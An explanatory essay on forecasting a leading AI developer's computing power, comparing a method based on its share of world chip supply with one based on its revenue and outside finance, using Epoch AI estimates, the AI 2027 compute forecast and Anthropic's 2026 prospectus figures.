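# Forecasting a leading AI developer's compute: from its share of world chip supply or from its revenue

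## What is being forecast, and the two routes to it

An AI developer's computing power, or compute, is the fleet of specialised chips it uses to train models, test research ideas and answer customers' requests. The *leading developer* is the company with the most compute for frontier AI (the most capable general models) at a given date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI, publishes estimates for five large American developers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the most compute at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million. The 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the order of the two is far from certain. A forecast of the leading developer's compute is for whichever company leads in the forecast year, even when the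 forecaster starts from OpenAI's accounts.

Forecasts of AI progress need an estimate of a developer's compute because compute limits almost everything the developer does. A training run occupies chips for months, so the size of the fleet limits the size of the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Three companies are a small sample, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all of them. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Researchers use experiments to find better algorithms, and some formal models of AI progress make the pace of algorithmic improvement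 depend directly on the compute available for experiments.

In 2025 OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and development and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI. Because serving customers takes compute, a developer short of chips sells less. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports the company's own figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Capacity was 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts, and annualised revenue was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, took this as evidence that more compute would have brought faster growth. She may be right, but revenue also pays for chips, and since both roughly tripled each year, the figures aren't enough to establish which drove the other. A forecaster can therefore start from the developer's chips or from its revenue.

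### Counting chips

Developers use several makes of chip, so a forecast needs a common unit. An *H100-equivalent* (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert a number of chips to H100e, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* multiplies it by the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second and divides by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is less powerful, so roughly 700,000 of them count as only about 470,000 H100e.

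The H100e unit is based on chips' paper specifications and largely leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that over one year, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So a forecast in H100e can be right about the size of the fleet and still understate how much more work the fleet can do.

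The *world stock* is all AI chips sold to date, measured in H100e. Yearly production is a flow that adds to this stock. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the AI 2027 scenario's supplement on computing power, forecasts production of 11 million H100e in 2025 and a stock of 18 million at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 to roughly 20 million. By that estimate, two thirds of all the AI computing power ever sold was less than a year old at the end of 2025, so failing to subtract worn-out chips adds little error to the count.

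Some of those chips were not yet running because they were in storage, in transit or waiting for installation. The *operational stock* includes only chips that are installed and running. At the end of 2025 it was about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were 8.7% of the chips sold, 11% of an operational stock of 16 million and 14.5% of one of 12 million. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI has 10% to 15% of the world's compute is based on running chips. The *compute share* in the equations below is a share of the world stock, so it is lower.

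### Owning compute and using it

Most companies that own AI chips are not the ones whose models run on them. Five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used. Google, by contrast, owned about 5 million H100e, more than any other company, but it rents part of this to outside customers and uses another part for products such as advertising. DeepMind could use perhaps a third.

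The compute a developer can use, whoever owns it, limits its research and sales. Use can also shift suddenly. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 280,000 H100e. The deal moved that capacity from one developer to another without changing its owner or the world stock of chips.

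"Use" here means the chips are available to the developer, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI does not try to estimate idle time.

The same distinction applies to spending. Companies that build data centres record their spending on buildings and chips as *capital expenditure* (capex). A developer that rents pays for the same chips later, by the hour. Its *compute budget* is what it spends on computing power in a year. Adding the builders' capex to the developer's rent would count the same hardware twice.

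Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, so forecasters have to decide whether the compute behind those sales counts as the developer's or the cloud company's. Anthropic pays for the chips behind such sales and records the full revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting and says this choice may change its estimates by 10% to 25%. Either convention works as long as the forecaster applies it to both the dollars and the chips.

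### Yearly totals and run rates

Compute is measured at a date, whereas accounts cover a period. A *run rate* makes the two easier to compare by scaling a recent month's or quarter's revenue or spending up to a year. The run rate is close to the yearly total for a company that grows slowly, but not for AI developers growing this quickly. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.5 billion, but according to Epoch AI its run rate was $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $30 billion by the end of March. Similarly, OpenAI's $6 billion figure for 2024 is an annualised rate, and its revenue for the year was about $3.7 billion.

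A forecaster estimating a developer's compute at the end of a year should use its spending rate at that time. Total spending for the year gives a figure closer to the developer's average compute during the year, which is much smaller if the company is growing fast.

### Two equations for one quantity

The whole subject can be written with eight symbols, all referring to the same date.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
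|---|---|---|
| q | Compute that the developer uses | H100e |
| K | World stock | H100e |
| s | Compute share | % of K |
| B | Compute budget, as a run rate | dollars a year |
| p | Effective price: what the developer pays for one H100e for one hour, after discounts and across its mix of chips | dollars per hour |
| R | Revenue, as a run rate | dollars a year |
| N | Non-compute costs, such as salaries and data | dollars a year |
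| F | Outside finance spent on compute: equity, debt, supplier credit or a parent company's profits | dollars a year |

The *supply-share method* works from the top down, from the world's chips to the developer's part of them:

q = s × K

The *revenue-and-finance method* works from the bottom up. A year has 8,760 hours, so q H100e at a price of p dollars an hour cost 8,760 × p × q dollars a year. Turned round, this gives the compute that a budget can pay for:

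q = B / (8,760 × p), with B = R − N + F

Anthropic at the end of 2024 is a real example of the second equation. The company reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers that it was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended. At an estimated price of $1.95 an hour, each H100e cost about $17,100 a year, so dividing the spending rate by this cost gives 209,000 H100e. Using the 2024 total instead of the spending rate would give 146,000, which is 30% too low.

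Outside finance, F, is the part of the money a company raises that it spends on compute in the period. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute and had revenue of $3.7 billion, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. Even if it had had no other costs, investors would have had to supply about $3.1 billion, and they also had to cover all its salaries. F is negative for a company that earns more than it spends.

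Both equations are true of any past date by definition. The share is the fraction of the world stock that the developer used, the effective price is what it paid divided by the chip-hours it received, and outside finance is the part of the compute bill that the money left over from sales did not cover. If two estimates for a past date disagree, at least one input was measured badly. Epoch AI's two estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 are close, at 1.74 million H100e based on the company's electrical capacity and 1.64 million based on its cloud spending. For the end of 2024, the same two approaches give 384,000 and 506,000. That gap comes from uncertain inputs, such as the price and the spending rate at the turn of the year.

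For a future date none of the terms is known. The methods can then differ only in how they project them.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 10% of a world stock of 30 million H100e, or 3 million. Its revenue is $25 billion a year, its non-compute costs are $10 billion, and it raises $15 billion of outside finance, which leaves $30 billion for compute. One H100e costs about $10,000 a year at $1.14 an hour, so the budget also pays for 3 million, and the two routes agree, as they must when both describe the present.

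Two forecasters project the developer's compute a year ahead, one by each route. The first expects the world stock to reach 75 million H100e and the developer's share to rise to 12%. The second expects revenue of $60 billion, non-compute costs of $20 billion, outside finance of $32 billion and a price of $0.91. Both arrive at 9 million H100e. The second forecaster then has doubts about sales and lowers next year's revenue to $45 billion, leaving the other inputs unchanged.

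| | Today | Next year | Next year, lower revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock K | 30 million | 75 million | 75 million |
| Compute share s | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| **q from supply and share** | **3.0 million** | **9.0 million** | **9.0 million** |
| Revenue R | $25bn | $60bn | $45bn |
| Non-compute costs N | $10bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| Outside finance F | $15bn | $32bn | $32bn |
| Compute budget B | $30bn | $72bn | $57bn |
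| Effective price p | $1.14 | $0.91 | $0.91 |
| **q from revenue and finance** | **3.0 million** | **9.0 million** | **7.15 million** |

The two forecasts differ by nearly 2 million H100e, and they cannot both be right because the developer will have only one fleet. If 9 million is right, investors must put in another $15 billion, the price must fall to $0.72, or the company must cut its other costs by three quarters. If none of these is plausible, the developer's share will be 9.5% instead of 12%. The equations do not determine which of these will happen, but they narrow a vague disagreement about compute to a specific one about finance, prices or shares.

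### What each method assumes and what it omits

A forecaster who uses the supply-share method takes chip production from estimates of what factories can make, then assumes a share for the leading developer. The result depends heavily on that share. Dean raises it from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027, which would multiply the developer's compute three- or fourfold even if the world stock did not grow. The method does not include whether the developer can pay for the compute. Dean projects the developer's compute costs and revenue, but derives the costs from the compute, so a shortage of money would not lower the forecast.

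The revenue-and-finance method makes assumptions about sales, other costs, investors' willingness to pay and the price of compute, but it leaves out the world's supply of chips. If the budget is large enough, the forecast will have the developer buying more H100e than anyone has made. Long before that point, buyers competing for scarce chips push up the price that the forecaster assumed. This may have begun already. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. At the end of 2025 the leading developers still had a good deal of *headroom*, the part of the world stock that they did not yet use and could take over. The five largest together probably used less than half of the running chips.

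The simple forms of both methods also leave out the feedback loop between compute and sales. A developer that gets fewer chips this year has less to sell, which lowers next year's revenue and its budget for later chips.

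## Projecting from the world supply of AI chips

Dean's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In counting the world's chips, he includes only those at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. The A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021, meets that threshold, but ordinary processors don't.

### How many chips the world can make

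In the forecast, the average new chip each year does 1.35 times as much computing per unit of silicon area as the year before, and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much area. Multiplied together, these rates give supply growth of 2.23x a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25x.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
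| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e made in the year | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock at the end of the year | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

Multiplying the top two rows gives roughly the H100e made that year. The stock is slightly below the running total in some years because Dean assumes chips last about four years.

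He gets the 1.35x rate by extending a historical trend from Epoch AI, and checks it against Nvidia's plans. The Rubin chip, which he expects to be in wide use by 2027, should perform six times as many operations per second as an H100. Rubin has about 2.4 times as much silicon, so the gain per unit of area is 2.5x over three years, or about 1.36x a year. Area is the right basis because a chip with twice the silicon takes up twice the factory capacity.

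For 2027 Dean uses 2.4 instead of the trend's 2.2, mainly because he expects AI systems to help design specialised inference chips by then. So the supply forecast depends a little on the scenario's fast progress. Without the extra gain, production in 2027 would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

The 1.65x rate depends on three stages of manufacture, any of which could slow the others. Factories print circuits on silicon discs called wafers, memory makers supply specialized fast memory, and packaging plants join the chips to the memory.

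Wafers were plentiful when Dean wrote. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates AI chip manufacturing, could have produced about 70 million H100-sized chips in 2023 on its two most advanced processes, and AI chips used at most 3% of that capacity. Some of the lines reportedly ran at only 70% of capacity. AI companies could therefore expand by taking over capacity that had been used for other products. Dean calculates that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the existing capacity by 2027.

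Advanced packaging was a much tighter constraint. It places the processor and its memory close together, with dense wiring between them, so data can move fast enough to keep the processor busy. AI chips already used most of TSMC's packaging capacity, so growth had to come from new lines. TSMC had expanded that capacity 2.5x between 2023 and 2024 but planned to grow it only 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean expects the company to beat its plans and reach 2x. He then divides by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make and more of them will fail, which leaves about 1.65x.

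Dean treats high-bandwidth memory the same way. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips, and the stacks were going from 8 layers to 12 and then 16. Production lines grew 2.5x in 2024, while SK Hynix, the largest supplier, expected demand to grow 1.6x a year after that. He again assumes 2x growth and divides by 1.2.

Both limits therefore rest on the judgement that suppliers would build faster than they had planned. If suppliers kept to 1.6x, with the same deduction for difficulty, chip area would grow 1.33x a year and the world stock would reach only about 63 million H100e at the end of 2027. If they reached 2x and the new designs caused no losses, the stock would reach about 157 million.

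Dean expects wafer supply to limit AI chip production after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. Once AI chips have displaced most other products on the advanced production lines, their output can grow only about as fast as the lines' capacity, around 15% a year. Dean doesn't show how he gets to 1.25x, and his own figures suggest the limit would take hold gradually. If the 2023 capacity of 70 million chips grows 15% a year, the 25 million AI chips he forecasts for 2027 would use only a fifth of that year's capacity.

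Growth in the world stock would also slow later than growth in production. If chip output grew 1.25x and efficiency still improved 1.35x, factories would make about 101 million H100e in 2028, and the stock would still double that year, from 100 million to 200 million.

### From the world stock to the leader's share

Dean starts by estimating each company's share at the end of 2024. Reports of OpenAI's costs suggested that the company rented about 250,000 H100s on average that year. Its use was growing quickly, so he puts the year-end figure at 460,000, or about 5% of the world stock.

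For 2025, Dean uses the spending plans of the companies that own the chips, which amounts to applying the revenue-and-finance method to them. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending. Dean assumes that 70% of it goes on AI servers, up from 55% the year before, and that Microsoft pays about $23,000 per H100e, which gives it 2.4 million more. Similar calculations add 2.2 million each for Amazon and Google, 1.6 million for Meta and 1.3 million for xAI (now SpaceXAI). These purchases total 9.7 million of the 11 million H100e that Dean expects the world to make, leaving only 1.3 million for Oracle, China and everyone else.

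No company had announced its spending for 2027, so he reasons about each company separately for that year. He assumes for illustration that OpenAI is the leading developer.

| Developer | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | Microsoft builds for it, and later it builds its own data centres |
| Google, frontier AI only | 6% | 16% | Google moves 90% of its chips to this work, up from about 30% |
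| xAI | 2% | 12% (9% in the forecast for owners) | AI revenue and Elon Musk's backing |
| China, frontier AI only | 2% | 12% | A single national effort takes 90% of the country's chips |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | Amazon builds to meet its demand |
| Meta, frontier AI only | 4% | 6% | Meta moves 80% of its chips to this work, but low revenue from its open models slows its building |

Most of the reasons are financial. Microsoft and Amazon expand because they expect OpenAI and Anthropic to keep buying, and Meta falls behind because its models earn too little. In Dean's forecast, the leader spends about $90 billion on its own data centres, enough for 6% of the world's compute, which he says fits a revenue run rate of $50 billion at the end of 2026. At this step, the supply-share method therefore uses the reasons behind the revenue-and-finance method, but not its budget calculation.

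Google's share of the chips that companies own falls from 21% to 18%, but the share it uses for frontier AI nearly triples because it moves chips from other work. This requires no new spending, but Google would have to run everything else, including the recommendation systems that now use most of its chips, on a tenth of its fleet.

The six developers in the table go from less than a quarter of the world's compute to about three quarters, which would use up most of the room for their combined share to grow. Dean expects this concentration because a lead compounds, since the leader can buy more compute with its revenue and, in the scenario, its own AI systems also speed up its research. He says this is relatively uncertain and that the leader in his projections could stand for any of the top three companies.

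If the leader's share of the world stock grows 1.5x a year and the stock itself grows 2.25x a year, the leader's compute grows 3.4x a year. Over three years, its compute rises from 460,000 H100e to about 18 million, roughly a 40-fold increase. Growth in the world stock accounts for a factor of about 12, and growth in the leader's share accounts for a factor of a little over 3.

The leader's share is about as uncertain as the stock. The table below uses the stocks from the three packaging and memory outcomes described above. The 9% is the share Dean gives for the leader in late 2025.

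| Leader's share, end of 2027 | Stock of 63 million | Stock of 100 million | Stock of 157 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (no rise after 2025) | 5.7 million | 9 million | 14 million |
| 15% | 9.5 million | 15 million | 24 million |
| 20% | 13 million | 20 million | 31 million |

### What the leader would spend

Dean converts growth in compute into growth in spending by dividing the 3.4x by the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. He expects that improvement to average about 1.4x a year, so spending grows about 2.4x a year. The improvement is around 1.5x a year at first and only 1.2x in 2027, when he expects competition for chips to push prices up.

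His forecast contains two different series for the leader's spending. One is in a table of how the leader uses its compute and gives 2027 spending by quarter as $20 billion, $25 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion. The other is in a table of costs and revenue. Dividing each series by the average compute in the usage table gives the hourly price it implies.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
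| Average compute in use | 0.25 million | 1 million | 4 million | 10.75 million |
| **Spending, usage table** | **$5.4bn** | **$12.5bn** | **$30bn** | **$120bn** |
| Implied price per H100e-hour | $2.47 | $1.43 | $0.86 | $1.27 |
| **Spending, financial table** | **$6bn** | **$16bn** | **$40bn** | **$100bn** |
| Implied price per H100e-hour | $2.74 | $1.83 | $1.14 | $1.06 |

The financial series is about 30% higher than the usage series for 2025 and 2026 and 17% lower for 2027. Dean doesn't explain the difference, but the financial series fits his other assumptions better. Its implied price falls quickly until 2026 and slowly in 2027, by an average factor of 1.4 a year, matching the improvement he assumes. In the usage series, the price falls to $0.86 and then rises by almost half in 2027. He also labels the usage section a best guess and the financial section an informed forecast.

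The financial series is therefore the better one to quote. Anyone who compares AI 2027 with actual spending should say which series they used, because the choice changes the 2026 forecast by $10 billion. The financial table also projects revenue of $140 billion in 2027, more than the compute bill.

Both series are annual totals. The run rate at the end of 2027 is $180 billion, four times the last quarter's $45 billion.

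### Slower growth in supply

Dean's tables stop at 2027. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about Europe's place in AI, revises the AI Futures Project's supply forecast and extends it to 2031. It measures the world's AI compute by the electrical power of its data centres, in gigawatts (GW). Measured this way, compute used to grow 3.4x a year and now grows about 2.2x, and the scenario projects that growth will slow to 1.25x by 2031. (Dean's figure for the leader's compute is also 3.4x, but the match is a coincidence.) World compute would rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. The AI Futures Project had projected 435 GW for 2030.

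Juijn and colleagues expect the slowdown mainly because of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on wafers. They assume that the world will have around 700 of these machines by 2031. If the machines made only AI chips, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. Juijn and colleagues treat half of that, 390 to 430 GW, as a conservative upper limit. Their forecast requires roughly 340 GW of new capacity, or around 40% of what all the machines could produce. By comparison, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's advanced lines in 2023. Limited EUV capacity would explain the wafer limit that Dean expected after 2027.

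Both forecasts include growth of 1.25x a year, but Dean's figure is for the number of chips made each year, while Juijn and colleagues' is for all the compute that exists. The latter implies a much sharper slowdown. If total compute reaches 370 GW after growing 1.25x in a year, about 75 GW was added that year, and yearly additions of that size would barely be growing any more.

The growth rate also depends on the unit. On the trend that Dean uses, chips do 1.26x more computing per watt each year, so growth of 1.25x in gigawatts would be nearly 1.6x in H100e. The revision also doesn't lower the forecast for the next year or two. Dean's figures for power grow 1.9x in 2026 and 2.1x in 2027, slightly less than the current rate of 2.2x given by Juijn and colleagues.

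Shares also depend on the unit. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100e, because its chips need more power for the same work. A forecaster who multiplied China's share in gigawatts by the world's stock in H100e would overestimate China's compute by more than a factor of two.

### Ceilings on spending

Some older forecasts limited compute by capping how much anyone would spend on it. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) forecasts when AI will transform the economy and, according to Epoch AI, treats compute as a key bottleneck. Cotra starts from a training run that costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending on the largest run then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, after which it grows only as fast as that economy. She chose 1% by comparing it with spending on past megaprojects such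 as the Manhattan Project. Reaching the ceiling from $1 billion takes about eight doublings, or sixteen years.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) is closer to the supply-share method. It expresses spending on the largest training run as world spending on computing multiplied by the fraction that goes to that run. This is q = s × K with a training run in place of a company. The run can take at most about 10% of a year's computing, for example 30% of all chips for four months.

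In the model, world spending on AI chips can rise until it reaches 10% of world GDP, about $10 trillion a year. Davidson derives this limit from the 60% of GDP that now goes to wages. If AI did much of the work that people do today, companies might spend a similar share of GDP on renting chips. He lowers that share to 10% to allow for other costs and cheaper AI labour.

Davidson expects factory capacity, rather than willingness to pay, to limit how fast the world approaches that ceiling once governments and large companies recognise what AI could be worth. He guesses that the number of chips would then grow at a continuous rate of 22% a year, or about 1.25x annually. He reached this figure by averaging rough evidence from TSMC's revenue growth, munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

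Davidson's rate is the same as Dean's for chip production after 2027, though they use largely different evidence. Dean's rate of 1.65x before 2027 doesn't necessarily contradict Davidson, who would have been surprised by anything above about 1.5x, because Davidson was estimating how fast factories could expand their output of all chips. He noted that AI chips were already growing faster than his central rate, probably because they were displacing other products. Dean relies on the same displacement until 2027.

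Neither ceiling would change a forecast for 2027. Dean projects that the whole world will spend $1 trillion on AI data centres that year, a tenth of Davidson's limit. Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP is roughly $300 billion for a single training run, at least twice what the leading developer in Dean's projection spends on all its compute in 2027. Ceilings like these are useful for forecasts over several decades, where an exponential trend would otherwise outgrow the economy.

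A fixed ceiling also has no effect until spending reaches it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, limits investment more gradually through adjustment costs. In the model, expanding compute quickly costs extra, so investors spread the building over more years even when they could afford to do it at once.

### Dividing the total among models

A forecaster can also divide the world's compute among models instead of companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) does this to estimate how many models will exceed regulators' compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

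They first project the total compute for AI, which grows 4.1x a year. They allocate 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, as Dean does, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models by size. The largest model of the year gets between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. All models within a factor of ten of the largest, including the largest, get about 90% in total, and those in the next factor of ten get about 9%. This gives 165 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306.

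Kumar and Manning ran the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside its 90% interval. This result gives some support to the way they divide compute among models, but the test is weak because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023.

Kumar and Manning's projection of total compute is less reliable. Their growth rate of 4.1x is a weighted average, three quarters Dean's rate of 3.4x and one quarter a historical rate of 6.3x. But Dean's 3.4x is for the leading developer, and his figure for the world is 2.25x. Kumar and Manning took the extra 1.5x to mean that the world was using more of its chips, but it is the rise in the leader's share. (They also swap his rates for chip efficiency and chip output, which doesn't change the product.) With 2.25x, the average would be about 3.3x, total compute in 2028 would be about 40% of their projection, and fewer models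 would be above the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) approaches the same question from the other direction. It starts with investment in the largest training run, which had been growing about 3x a year, and works out the other models from there. In two of the three draft scenarios, all the training runs together needed an unreasonably large amount of power in 2030, so Epoch lowered the investment it assumed. The median scenario still has a $200 billion training cluster in 2030.

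### Strengths, and signs of a wrong share

Epoch AI's correction shows why a world total is useful. A forecast built from one company's plans can look reasonable until someone adds up every company's plans. In the supply-share method, the shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so a forecaster who raises OpenAI's share has to lower someone else's.

Chip supply is also fairly predictable two or three years ahead. Davidson found estimates that a chip factory takes two to five years to build, and suppliers announce much of their expansion in advance. Forecasting supply therefore requires little information from AI developers' private accounts.

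The share has no such physical basis, and a mistake in it is easy to miss. A forecaster who expects the leader to have 15% of 60 million H100e and one who expects 9% of 100 million both forecast 9 million. The leader's compute can therefore match the forecast even when both inputs are wrong, so the share needs its own checks.

The simplest check is to compare growth rates, because a developer's share rises only if its compute grows faster than the world's. For Dean's path, the developer's compute has to grow 1.5 times as fast every year. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, but it has too little data for a firm trend. OpenAI internally forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, the company plans to grow 2.5x a year.

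How much this would raise OpenAI's share depends on how fast world capacity grows. If world capacity grows 2.2x a year from 30 GW at the start of 2026, it reaches 145 GW two years later, and OpenAI's share goes from about 6% to about 8%. If it grows only 1.8x a year, it reaches 97 GW and the share is about 12%. In both cases the share rises more slowly than Dean's 1.5x a year, even though both assume that OpenAI meets an ambitious plan.

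If a forecast gives the leader too large a share, other users will turn out to have more chips than the forecast left for them. In Dean's forecast, the share of the world's compute held by users outside the six large frontier efforts falls from about three quarters to about a quarter. For that to happen, Google would have to give most of its chips to frontier AI, and cloud companies would have to sell a much smaller part of their capacity to ordinary customers. Both changes would be visible well before the end of 2027.

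Another check on a projected share is whether the leader can afford it. At the $1.06 per H100e-hour that Dean's financial table implies for 2027, 20% of a stock of 100 million H100e would cost about $186 billion a year. The leader can hold that share only if its revenue and investors can cover the cost.

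## Building the budget from revenue and outside finance

To check whether a developer can afford its chips, outsiders need its accounts, but until late 2026 they had little more than leaks and company statements. Anthropic then had to publish detailed figures because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so its numbers still come from leaks. Anthropic may not be the leading developer, but its accounts are the best available for working through the method.

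To use the budget equation, B = R − N + F, a forecaster projects the current revenue run rate at a stated growth rate, subtracts staff and other non-compute costs, and adds the outside finance that the developer will spend on compute.

### Revenue and its growth

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Multiplying the latest quarter by four gives an annual run rate of about $68 billion.

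The filing also provides a check on the leaks. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion at the end of July. A quarter's revenue reflects the run rate around the middle of the quarter, so if growth was smooth, the filing implies about $63 billion for the same date, which is close to the press figure. OpenAI's run rate of more than $40 billion in August has not been checked in this way.

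The growth rate is a much bigger source of error than the starting point. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold over the year to the third quarter, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If sustained for a year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the third-quarter rate by 4.7.

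Commentators disagree about why growth slowed. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 to set off a burst of sales, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and that such bursts may fade until AI reaches another threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off the third quarter's growth. A forecaster who accepts the first explanation should project further slowing, while one who accepts the second can treat the quarter as a dip.

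The most common mistake at this step is to treat a run rate as yearly revenue. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of g each year, revenue for a year is the run rate at the end of that year multiplied by (1 − 1/g) / ln g. Revenue for the following year is the same run rate multiplied by (g − 1) / ln g.

| Yearly growth g | Past year's total, as a multiple of today's run rate | Next year's total, as a multiple of today's run rate |
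|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| 2x | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 3x | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| 5x | 0.50 | 2.49 |

A company that triples its sales each year has earned only about 60% of its current run rate over the past twelve months. Dividing this year's run rate by last year's total revenue therefore overstates the growth factor by more than half.

### Sales through cloud companies

When a customer buys through a cloud company, OpenAI books only its own share as revenue, while Anthropic books the full price and counts the cloud company's share as a cost. Here is the same $100 sale under each treatment, with made-up amounts for the cloud company's share and chip costs.

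| | Full price booked, as at Anthropic | Only the cut booked, as at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Cloud company's share, booked as a cost | $30 | none |
| Compute that the developer pays for | $50 | none |
| Left for the developer | $20 | $20 |

Both developers end up with $20, although one reports five times as much revenue. The difference doesn't matter if the forecaster uses only one company's accounts and subtracts everything that belongs in N. But a forecaster who takes Anthropic's revenue and subtracts only salaries will count the cloud company's $30 as money for chips.

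Ratios to revenue can't be applied from one company to the other either. The cost of compute is 50% of revenue in the first column and 0% in the second, even though the customer used the same chips. When You and Bye add the two companies' run rates to get $105 billion, they note that Anthropic's practice inflates its revenue relative to OpenAI's. The total is good enough for tracking growth, but it isn't the amount the two companies could spend.

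### Compute and other costs

Reports on the filing together give Anthropic's compute spending for each of the first three quarters of 2026. Hindustan Times puts compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports an increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, for the first nine months, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion and leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, gives the third-quarter cost as 58% of revenue, which comes to the same amount.

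Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. One can work out its remaining costs from this margin.

| Anthropic in 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.8bn |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
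| Other costs, without stock pay and donation charges | $1.9bn | $3.8bn | $4.6bn |
| Left over (adjusted operating profit) | −$0.6bn | $2.2bn | $2.5bn |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still spending about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of sales, but six months later it was spending 48 cents. The share then rose again because compute costs grew 77% in the third quarter. About $5.0 billion of that quarter's bill was for compute on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than the same compute on multi-year contracts, so the number of chips probably grew less than the bill did.

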